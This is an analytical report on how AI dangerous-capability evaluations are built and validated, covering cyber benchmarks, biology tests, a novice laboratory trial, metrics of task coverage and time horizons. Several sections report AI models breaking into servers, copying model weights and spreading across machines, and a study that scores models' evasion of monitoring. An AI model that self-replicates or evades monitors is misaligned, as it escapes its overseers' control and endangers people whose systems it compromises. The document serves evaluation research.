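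GPT-6 Astra's discoveries included a flaw in a widely used open-source database that let it run its own code on the server, and one in an up-to-date mobile device that let an app change text messages it only had permission to read. It also found a flaw in a common web browser's JavaScript engine. A test on a real product can still be easier than attacking that product in normal use. Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox for this challenge, so a complete attack on an ordinary browser would need a second flaw.

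The set has 226 challenges, so one unusual target can't account for the rise from 34 to 86 solved. But Irregular doesn't say how it chose the targets, so the overall rate of 38% can't be taken as the share of real products that GPT-6 Astra can break into. Breaking into one product is usually only part of an attack. Irregular tests longer operations with CyScenarioBench, on which GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% and GPT-5.6 Sol 27%. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

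Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI tested the same model and concluded that it could compromise a hardened network, and that this supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which requires success against hardened targets. The two conclusions may be compatible, because a well-designed network can still depend on a product with an undiscovered flaw, and Zero Energy lacked a security team and one of Windows' own protections. If AISI added both and ran the same models again, it would learn how much their success depended on the absence of these defences.

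## Hazards that cannot be tested directly

AISI can make its next range more realistic by adding a security team, but a fully realistic test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would be a crime and might start an outbreak. Self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself onto other computers and keeps running there, poses a different problem. Nearly everything researchers know about it comes from controlled experiments, so evaluators have no real incidents to base their tasks on and can't say what a typical one would look like.

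When evaluators cannot test a hazard directly, they test substitutes. One is a safe analogue, a harmless activity that resembles the dangerous one. The other is a set of component tasks, each testing one step that the dangerous event would presumably require.

### Written tests of biology

Written questions are the easiest substitute for biological work. Virology experts developed and reviewed the 279 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives an AI model's score on part of the test, states that the questions exclude explicitly hazardous material. As with written questions about hacking, a high score shows knowledge but not the ability to act on it. The newer Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is closer in subject to the feared case because it covers extreme cases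 chosen for harm, namely pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons.

Beam's evaluators used only the 107 VCT questions that are entirely text. The other 172 require images, so the score doesn't measure whether the model can interpret what someone sees in a laboratory.

Comparisons with experts also need care because the experts' own scores can be low. Experts scored only 21.1% on the text-only questions, so a model could double their score and still get most of the answers wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that specialists with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on a private set of biology questions. The best models scored up to 1.6 times as high, or about 61%.

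AISI also has models write laboratory plans, and it has checked selected plans in a real laboratory. It found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts with only the internet. CSIS points out that this is evidence about writing plans, not about producing anything.

### A laboratory trial with novices

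Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help carries over to laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

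The team chose five tasks that together model reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Three formed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus. The other two were pipetting, a basic skill that came first, and measuring RNA. The tasks require dexterity, specialized equipment and procedures that last several days, none of which a question set can test. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. For safety, the team used a harmless virus and made the tasks biologically unconnected, so that together they were not the steps for producing one real virus.

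Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence. With nine successes in total, the difference could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial assuming completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so its result is weak evidence that the models made no difference.

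The results showed some signs of a modest benefit from models. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, a larger share of the participants with models reached the step. In an analysis planned after the results were in, the team pooled all five tasks and estimated that models raise a novice's success rate on a "typical" reverse genetics task 1.4-fold. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it also includes no effect and a reduction. The estimate treats the five tasks as a random sample of such tasks, although the team chose them deliberately.

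The trial left out several obstacles. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and the materials, simplified the cloning, and didn't ask anyone to combine the steps into a single project. Participants didn't have to work in secret or handle a dangerous pathogen. In other ways the trial may have been harder than the real case, because participants couldn't study at home, ask a person for help or continue after eight weeks.

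The trial also provides little evidence about experts. CSIS describes a 2026 study in which expert researchers used specialized models to design viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the nearly 300 designs they tested worked. Models much stronger than those of mid-2025 have also appeared since the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

Evidence about how much the models help is also inconsistent. AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at laboratory work, but Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success at growing cells. People who use a model more may also differ in motivation or skill, so neither comparison is conclusive.

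### Splitting self-replication into parts

AISI tests for self-replication with component tasks. Its benchmark RepliBench has 20, covering four stages: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, installing the model on it and keeping the model running. One task requires the model to pass a financial service's identity checks, and another to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

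On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves and keep running. AISI stresses that the tasks are simplified and that success on them doesn't guarantee success in the real world.

An average of 60% across tasks isn't the chance of completing the whole chain. Suppose that self-replication has five necessary steps and that a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is

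$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

or 59%. But the steps may not be independent. If the failures all happen in the same runs, only 10% of runs fail and the true figure is 90%. If every failure happens in a different run, half of the runs fail and the figure is 50%. The general formula for a chain is

$$P(\text{all}) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_5 \mid A_1,\ldots,A_4)$$

where $A_i$ means that step $i$ succeeds, and each step's chance depends on what came before it. A component test usually starts from a tidy situation that the evaluator has prepared. In a real attempt, the model starts from whatever its previous step left behind.

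The laboratory trial shows how much dependence can matter.

| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% |
| All three, if independent | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| All three, observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Multiplying the rates understates the observed result by a factor of more than five in one group and nearly three in the other. It also reverses the order of the groups, though nine successes are too few to rank them reliably either way. The estimates are too low partly because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus, and probably also because the same capable people tended to succeed at several tasks.

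Recovery from errors can also raise the true success rate. If the model can retry each of the five steps once, and each attempt has the same 90% chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole chain about 95% of the time. This works only if the model notices each failure and nobody else does.

How evaluators count retries matters for the same reason. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families when one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. If attempts are independent, a 50% chance of at least one success in ten requires only a 7% chance per attempt. A model with that success rate on each of five steps has a 3% chance of completing all five with ten tries per step, and about a one in 740,000 chance with one try per step.

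An incomplete list of steps makes the estimated chance of success too high. If the five steps at 90% omit a sixth that succeeds only 20% of the time, the overall chance falls from 59% to 12%. The estimate can also be too low if the list includes a step that a model can avoid. With only four necessary steps instead of five, the chance rises to 66%.

### The whole chain on easy targets

In work from the research group Palisade, Air and colleagues tested the steps together. They instructed models to break into a deliberately weak server, copy an AI model onto it and get the copy running. Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights, so they copied the weights of Qwen, a family of models whose weights are public. The Qwen models copied their own weights. The rates below exclude runs in which the model refused.

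| Model | Took over the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, while GPT-5.4 did so in 33% of runs.

The three Claude models would have scored almost equally on a test of hacking alone. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the weights, while Opus 4.5 usually transferred them but couldn't get the copy to respond. So an evaluator who had built component tasks around Opus 4's main weakness would have learned less about Opus 4.5.

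Some failures happened between hacking and copying. Qwen3.5-122B took over the server in 30 runs but started the second agent, which was supposed to do the copying, in only 15 of them. Separate tests of hacking and copying could both have missed this problem. The problem depends on the set-up, however, because the Claude and GPT models did both jobs with a single agent.

The experiment also included a step that could be skipped. When copies of Qwen attacked a second server, 107 of 114 runs gained full control, but only 90 completed the planned login. Some runs skipped the login because the flaw in that server offered a more direct route.

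In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread through a chain of three more machines in under three hours, with no human help after the first instruction. This shows that a copy can make further copies, but one demonstration is not enough to estimate a success rate.

The targets were much easier than most real ones. They had no defensive layers, and each stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them. The researchers also told the models which server to attack and made sure that the server had the hardware to run a copy. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable, vulnerable servers is probably the main bottleneck in the real world, but they didn't test whether the models could do this. However, a system that copies itself may not need a high success rate to spread. If it succeeds in 6% of attempts, a copy that tries 17 suitable targets will produce about one new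 copy on average.

### What each substitute preserves

| Test | What it preserves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | Specialist knowledge | Practical work |
| Hong and colleagues' trial | Novices doing practical work, with real mistakes and delays | The dangerous virus, obtaining materials, joining the steps |
| RepliBench | Many different steps, including obtaining money and computing power | Getting from one step to the next |
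| Air and colleagues' experiment | A connected attack and copying process | Defences, finding targets, stealing a developer's guarded weights |

A safe analogue is most useful when the activity itself is difficult, such as keeping cells alive for weeks, because the harmless version is difficult in the same way. It is less useful when the difficulty comes from what makes the real case dangerous, such as a pathogen that could infect the person handling it. Component tasks can cover more of the obstacles and show which ones a model can already overcome. But they depend on the evaluator's list of steps, which nobody can check against a real event if none has happened.

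Connecting the components or making the analogue more realistic would reduce these errors but also bring the test closer to the hazard. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. None had high external validity, meaning that none gave good grounds for expecting its findings to hold in real use. The two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting findings. Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties.

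Evaluators can still check whether component scores predict the result of a larger test. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, scored 13 models on harmful motives, dangerous abilities and evasion of monitoring, and multiplied the three scores. The product correlated at 0.84 with the models' failure rate across 400 simulated scenarios, where failure meant completing a harmful goal without the monitor noticing. This is better evidence than the component scores alone. But Huang and colleagues built each scenario by combining one motive, one ability and one form of evasion from the same list they had used for the scores. If that list omits something that matters in a real loss of control, the scores and the simulations will both leave it out, and the correlation could still be high.

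## How coverage is measured

Evaluators measure how much of an existing list a task set covers, because they can't count hazards that nobody has thought of. They choose a list of categories, label each task with the category it tests, count the categories that have at least one task, and then check whether the empty ones matter.

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) reports an audit of this kind. The audit covers attacks on language models, such as tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules, rather than attacks by them, but the method is the same. The researchers made a 24-cell table, with the attacker's targets as rows and techniques as columns, and matched the attacks in six public benchmarks to the cells. At least 18 cells were empty. One benchmark, HarmBench, has 18 attack methods, but they fill at most four cells because they all have the same target and use only four kinds of technique.

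Let $f_k$ be 1 if category $k$ has at least one task and 0 if it has none. Plain coverage of a list of $K$ categories is

$$C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k f_k$$

which for the six benchmarks together is at most 6/24, or 25%. Weighted coverage adds up the weights of the filled categories:

$$C_w = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

where the weights of all the categories sum to one.

Plain and weighted coverage can differ a lot. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) records 13,873 actions from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. Impact, exfiltration, privilege escalation and lateral movement made up only 8.7% of those actions. A task set that included every ATT&CK tactic except these four would have a plain coverage of 10 out of 14, or 71%, but a coverage of 91% when weighted by recorded actions. The weighted figure reflects what these users mostly wanted from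 the model. But most of the missing tactics come after an attacker has gained access, and the 54 accounts that used the model for lateral movement averaged 56.4 on Anthropic's 100-point risk scale, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Weights based on harm would probably give these tactics more than 8.7%.

Sometimes the weights make little difference to the ranking. *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* (2022) rated defensive measures by seven metrics. The eight measures that ranked highest on plain technique coverage were also the top eight on five of the other six metrics.

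### A benchmark designed for coverage

Most of the task sets described so far started from existing material. In *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, Anurin, Ng and colleagues (2024) started from the list of categories in ATT&CK. They argued that some benchmarks claimed to measure general hacking ability but tested only parts of it, and they chose ATT&CK because it was the most widely adopted and comprehensive scheme available. They wrote 15 original challenges so that models could not have memorized the answers. Each challenge requires the model to apply a particular technique to obtain a flag. One involves hijacking another user's open connection to a remote machine, and another involves defacing a website. The researchers withheld the four hardest challenges, partly for safety and partly to have unseen tasks for later models.

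They used the April 2024 version of ATT&CK and report at least one technique in each of its 14 tactics.

| Unit of counting | In ATT&CK | Covered by 3CB | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| Techniques | 202 | 14 | 7% |
| Techniques and sub-techniques | 637 | 14 | 2% |

All three rows describe the same tasks. A coverage figure is therefore meaningless without the list it was measured against, and a short list makes complete coverage easy. Anurin and colleagues acknowledge that 3CB needs to extend to more techniques, and they invite others to help cover all 637. Writing one task for each technique would take more than 40 times as many tasks as they wrote.

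Dividing tactics into narrower techniques isn't always worth the work. When Murray and colleagues built their risk models, they considered whether to divide each tactic. They left reconnaissance whole because attackers almost always succeed at it, and left execution whole because none of the alternative techniques seemed especially relevant to language models. An evaluator could use the same reasoning to concentrate new tasks on the tactics where AI might make a difference.

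The published scores are now only of historical interest. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, lists GPT-4o's 2024 results on 3CB as a 73% success rate and 100% "coverage" (15 of 15 tasks). The survey uses "coverage" for the share of tasks that the model solved at least once, which is a property of the model. A benchmark with one trivial task per tactic would also have full coverage in the evaluator's sense, and any competent model tested on it would have full coverage in the survey's sense.

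### What a filled category can hide

One task may not represent its category well. 3CB's only task for initial access is a phishing attack on someone who opens every link they receive, so the model doesn't have to persuade anybody. Its only task for credential access is to find a password in a very long record of past commands. This task was hard enough to be one of the four withheld, but it is little evidence of whether a model could copy passwords from a computer's memory. Defense evasion is an even broader category, and 3CB has only two tasks for it. According to Guru and colleagues, MITRE listed 64 defense evasion techniques across company networks and mobile devices, and the banned accounts used 32 of them.

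Researchers who study defensive software have found the same problem within individual techniques. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) found that security products' ability to see a given technique varied greatly between evaluations, because attackers can carry out the same technique by completely different procedures. It concluded that even techniques are "too coarse-grained" for measuring detection. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that products covering the same technique don't consistently cover the same real threats. Procedures that look different to a defender may also require different skills of an attacker, so one task for each of the 202 techniques would still leave large gaps.

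Coverage also depends on how the tasks are labeled. 3CB's table puts no task under resource development, so its labels cover only 13 of the 14 tactics. The claim of full coverage depends on one task, in which the model creates a signing key and uses it to get a program past a signature check. The table classifies this task as defense evasion, but the paper's results section gives it the number of a resource development technique. Either label is defensible, since making the key is preparation and signing the program disguises it. Coverage is 93% if the task counts as defense evasion and 100% if it counts as resource development.

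Larger labelling projects have more disputes. *Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) used language models to match records of network attacks to techniques. In one dataset, the labellers split two against two on 34 cases. In other datasets, some disputes were over whether web traffic showed an attacker controlling a machine or stealing data from it, which are different tactics. The researchers dropped 12 techniques, 17.6% of their list, because they could not resolve disagreements about them. This avoids doubtful labels but also shrinks the denominator. If a dataset covers 28 techniques out of 68, removing 12 that it doesn't cover raises its coverage from 41% to 50%.

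Broad categories are easier to agree on. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* reports that when an AI model relabeled 200 attacks, it chose the same target 94.5% of the time. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, as Ding and Wu (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*. They had one AI model classify faults in CyberGym's tasks twice, and its labels agreed on 93% of tasks. Because the model could have made the same mistake twice, they also had people classify a sample of those tasks without seeing its labels, which led to two corrections.

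### New methods and combinations

ATT&CK is a record of observed behaviour, so a new way of attacking has no category until someone has used it and MITRE has added it. Guru and colleagues give the example of a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, in a spying campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025. The group received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques in 13 tactics, similar to dozens of medium-risk accounts. Its distinguishing feature was software that let the model carry out one stage after another without a person directing it, and ATT&CK had no entry for that.

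Across all 832 accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27. The score is Anthropic's own and partly measures how much the model contributed, so GTG-1002's reliance on automation probably helped raise its score. Even so, an evaluator who had set a separate task for each of the group's 30 techniques would not have tested the ability that worried Anthropic most.

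MITRE added AI-enabled techniques in October 2026, eleven months after Anthropic reported the campaign. Revisions like this also change the coverage of old task sets. For example, none of 3CB's 15 tasks involves switching off a defence, so now that Defense Impairment is a separate tactic, they might cover only 14 of 15 tactics.

A set of tasks can cover every technique without testing whether a model can combine them. A few 3CB tasks join two steps, such as scanning for a vulnerable service and then exploiting it, but most test one technique in a small environment built for it. To measure coverage of combinations, an evaluator could treat each of the 14 × 13 = 182 ordered pairs of tactics as a category, filled if some task requires the model to go from the first tactic to the second. The evaluator would first have to remove pairs that make no sense in an attack. A set of 14 isolated tasks,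 one for each tactic, would have 100% coverage by tactic and 0% by pair. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes a shift in research towards simulated networks that require models to chain different abilities, and these would cover many more pairs.

### Persuasion and evasion

Evaluations have covered two areas thinly for years. One is social engineering, in which the attacker manipulates people rather than machines. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a benchmark used in developing the Llama 3 models, added tests of automated social engineering, which its two predecessors lacked. The other is evading detection, which Rodriguez and colleagues said in 2025 that evaluators had neglected. This gap matters because attackers often want help with evasion. It was the most common tactic in Anthropic's data, and 84.4% of the banned accounts used the model for it.

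Benchmarks from 2026 only partly fill these gaps. *CritBench* has 81 tasks about the control systems of electrical substations, and its harder levels include evasion, but it is much less useful for ordinary company networks. Irregular tests both persuasion and evasion, but its challenges are private. AISI's Zero Energy range had no real users or security staff, so it tested neither persuasion nor evasion of human defenders.

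Broad descriptions can hide gaps in coverage. *SecRespond* (2026) describes another new benchmark, CyberModelArena from the security company Wiz, as covering the full attack lifecycle in five categories. A benchmark can cover all of so few categories and still barely test persuasion or evasion. An evaluator who cares about either should look for tasks where the attacker has to convince a person, or where an alert can end the attack.

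### Choosing a subset of a benchmark

Running a large benchmark in full every time a developer changes a model can cost too much, so researchers choose a subset of its tasks to represent it. Choosing this subset is easier than choosing tasks to represent real attacks, because the benchmark is a finite list of tasks and researchers can compare a model's score on the subset with its score on the full benchmark.

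Li, W and colleagues (*Feyospace-v1*, 2026) chose 200 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks for routine tests of their own models. An AI model first described each task by features such as its programming language, software project, type of flaw and how an input triggers that flaw. The descriptions left out scores and running times. The team then chose tasks to cover as many features as possible while keeping the same distribution of outcomes within each family of tasks. Finally, it made twelve swaps within groups to improve the weakest matches between omitted tasks and their representatives.

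The subset reduces the work of each evaluation by 86.7%. For four models, its success rate was within one percentage point of the rate on the full benchmark. A random sample of 200 tasks would typically be off by two or three points, so the selection seems to have helped. But if the team used the same models' outcomes to construct the subset, some of the agreement comes from fitting it to those models. The subset might be less accurate for a new model with different strengths. Li and colleagues still use the full benchmark for final results and to recalibrate the subset periodically.

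*cua-speedrun* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard, selects tasks by their scores alone. Each task gets a list of the results that earlier models achieved on it, and two tasks are close together if their lists are similar. The researchers look for the subset with the lowest value of

$$E = \frac{2\,\bar{d}_{\text{cross}} - \bar{d}_{\text{sub}} - \bar{d}_{\text{all}}}{\bar{d}}$$

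where $\bar{d}_{\text{cross}}$ is the average distance between a task in the subset and a task in the full benchmark. The averages within the subset and within the benchmark are $\bar{d}_{\text{sub}}$ and $\bar{d}_{\text{all}}$, which both count each task's distance of zero from itself, and $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between two different tasks in the benchmark. The result is zero if the subset has exactly the same mix of score patterns as the full benchmark. A program tries up to 100 starting subsets and keeps swapping one task for another until no swap reduces $E$.

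This method should estimate the average score well, but it does not account for the tasks' content. If earlier models did equally well on two kinds of flaw, the program treats them as interchangeable and may drop one kind altogether. Li and colleagues' use of features guards against this.

CyberGym's designers also recommend a set of only ten tasks, chosen to balance flaws that frontier agents usually reproduce with ones they rarely do. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, ran twelve versions of small open-weight models on it, three times per task. Every version solved most of the six easier tasks, so almost all the differences between versions came from the other four. Four versions tied for first place with 21 successes each in 30 runs. Because the set is balanced by difficulty, its average isn't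 an estimate of the score on all 1,507 CyberGym tasks, although García-Carrasco and colleagues call the set representative.

A good subset also reproduces the benchmark's faults. Ding and Wu found inconsistent materials in 338 of CyberGym's tasks, or 22.4%. In some, the description and the reference crash report pointed to different flaws. A subset of 200 tasks with the same share would contain about 45 with inconsistent materials.

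Subsets also inherit scoring errors from the full benchmark. CyberGym's automatic check can accept an input that triggers the wrong flaw. In one full run by the model GLM-5.3, requiring the right flaw reduced the success rate from 85.3% to 78.8%. An AI model made many of the judgements about which flaw was triggered, and Ding and Wu say that these need independent checking. Whatever the correct figure is, a subset that matched the official score perfectly would give 85.3%.

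A subset of a benchmark cannot include anything the designers left out. CyberGym has no logic errors, so no 200-task subset of it has any.

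## How representativeness is tested

Full coverage guarantees only that every category contains at least one task. To find out whether a score is a good guide to real attacks, evaluators must compare their tasks with something outside the set. The weakest check is to ask experts whether the tasks look right. Evaluators can go further by comparing the tasks with data on real attacks, or by changing the mix of tasks and seeing whether the result holds. The strongest checks test whether the score predicts performance on tasks the evaluator hasn't used, and then whether it predicts what happens in the real world.

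### Expert judgement

Experts who review a test judge what psychologists call face validity and content validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define face validity as whether a test looks like a valid representation of its subject. Content validity concerns the test's coverage of that subject. Both are part of construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what the test is meant to measure.

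Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have had experts review their tasks. The NCSC reviewed the design of Zero Energy, for example, and virologists reviewed the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test. This kind of review catches obvious mistakes, such as a network that no company would run. But an expert who approves each task separately hasn't judged whether the mix of tasks is representative, and people often judge how typical something is by how close it is to an ideal.

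Bean and colleagues also looked at how designers choose tasks, with 29 experts reviewing 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. They report that 27% of the benchmarks used convenience sampling, which means taking tasks from material that was easy to get. (Another passage implies that this figure excludes a further 12.3% that used only convenience sampling, so the total may be 39%.) Only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling. It was more common to pick tasks deliberately from a defined range, or to take those that met a fixed rule, as CVE-Bench did by taking critical flaws from a six-week period.

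Convenience sampling can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it claimed to measure, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The papers also cover subjects such as reasoning and programming, so the figures may not apply to tests of dangerous capabilities.

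### Comparing tasks with real attacks

Suppose that an evaluator knows what share of real attacks falls into each category, $w_c$, and what share of the tasks does, $q_c$. A simple measure of the mismatch is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |q_c - w_c|$$

which is the share of tasks that would have to move to another category for the two mixes to match. In the earlier example of ten tasks, eight used unknown flaws, which begin only 10% of attacks. There $D$ is 0.7, so seven of the ten tasks are in the wrong place.

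Good data for this comparison are scarce, but Anthropic's records of banned accounts allow a rough one. The benchmark 3CB has at least one task each for impact, exfiltration, privilege escalation and lateral movement. These tactics therefore account for at least 4 of its 15 tasks, or 27%, about three times their 8.7% share of the recorded actions. 3CB's designers wanted coverage, so this difference isn't necessarily a fault, but the benchmark's average score doesn't estimate how well a model would have served the people Anthropic banned.

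Two tasks in the same category can also differ in everything that makes them hard. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI models can do on their own, tried to measure some of these differences for software and research tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). They labelled each task for 16 "messiness" factors, which they expected to be more common in real work than in benchmarks. One factor is an environment that changes even if the model does nothing, and another is the chance to make a mistake that can't be undone.

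The average task had 3.2 of the 16 factors and no task had more than 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. They didn't score any real attacks, but an intrusion into a defended company would probably score well above 3.2 too, because the defenders change the network as they respond and one careless command can set off an alarm.

Among tasks of the same length, each extra messiness factor lowered the models' success rate by about eight percentage points. A suite with too few messy tasks will therefore make models look better at real work than they are. But the size of the error is hard to estimate. Seven extra factors would lower the success rate by 57 points, which is impossible for a model that starts below 57%, so the effect can't stay linear far outside the range tested. Messiness also explained only a quarter of the variation that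 task length didn't explain. And Kwa and colleagues chose the factors partly because they expected models of the time to struggle with them, which probably exaggerates the effect.

Messiness had little effect on the trend. Between early 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half of the suite. So a suite that is too clean may still show fairly well how fast models are improving, even if it overstates their abilities.

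### Changing the mix of tasks

An evaluator who has no data on real attacks can still check whether the result depends on which tasks happened to be in the set. METR's time horizons are a useful example because METR has published them for more than one version of its suite. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on the tasks or estimates how long they would take, runs each model about eight times per task, and fits a curve:

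$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success, $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, $p$ is 50%.

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes), with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*). In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the same model 320 minutes, with an interval of roughly 3 to 12 hours. METR had also changed the software that runs the tests, but on the old tasks the new software gave a slightly lower estimate, 270 minutes.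 The new tasks therefore probably account for the rise, though chance differences between runs could explain some of it.

A change of 11% is small beside intervals this wide. Several other models moved much further.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
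| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

Estimates for the older models fell and those for the newer ones rose, which made progress look faster and shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that the exercise showed how important it is to define the distribution it wants to measure.

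In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent time horizons by up to about 20%, and tested how much other choices mattered. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that dropping the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, changed most horizons by 5% to 10% but reduced that of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a handful of eight-hour machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them, and the model seems to be unusually good at optimization in general. If so, both figures are correct, but for different mixes of tasks.

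Even the easiest tasks can affect the result. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few odd failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower. Without them, the curve dropped more steeply and reached 50% success at a shorter task length. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its estimates, often a factor of two in either direction.

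The differences are far larger when the subject of the tasks changes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks. The best models of the time had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more on software, mathematics contests and science questions. On tasks that require operating a computer through its screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Questions about longer videos were hardly any more difficult than questions about shorter ones, so a horizon in minutes of video wouldn't mean much. METR listed CVE-Bench and other dangerous-capability benchmarks only as possible future work.

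AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* has since estimated time horizons for hacking at an 80% success rate. It uses self-contained tasks, such as reverse engineering and attacks on websites, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these conditions Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, and the estimate also applies to other tasks "so long as they are similar to those in our narrow cyber suite". This condition defines a narrow target population unusually clearly.

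In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of the earlier models was left out. This suggests that the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one of those models, but it doesn't test whether different tasks would change it.

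A separate set of tasks provides a partial check. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm Lyptus Research worked with ten security professionals and found that time horizons on hacking tasks had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. That rate is fairly close to METR's, but the horizons differ. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about three hours on Lyptus's tasks, while METR estimated 12 hours on its own, mostly software tasks. Lyptus's limit of two million tokens may explain part of the gap, but anyone who cites a time horizon should still name the tasks used to measure it.

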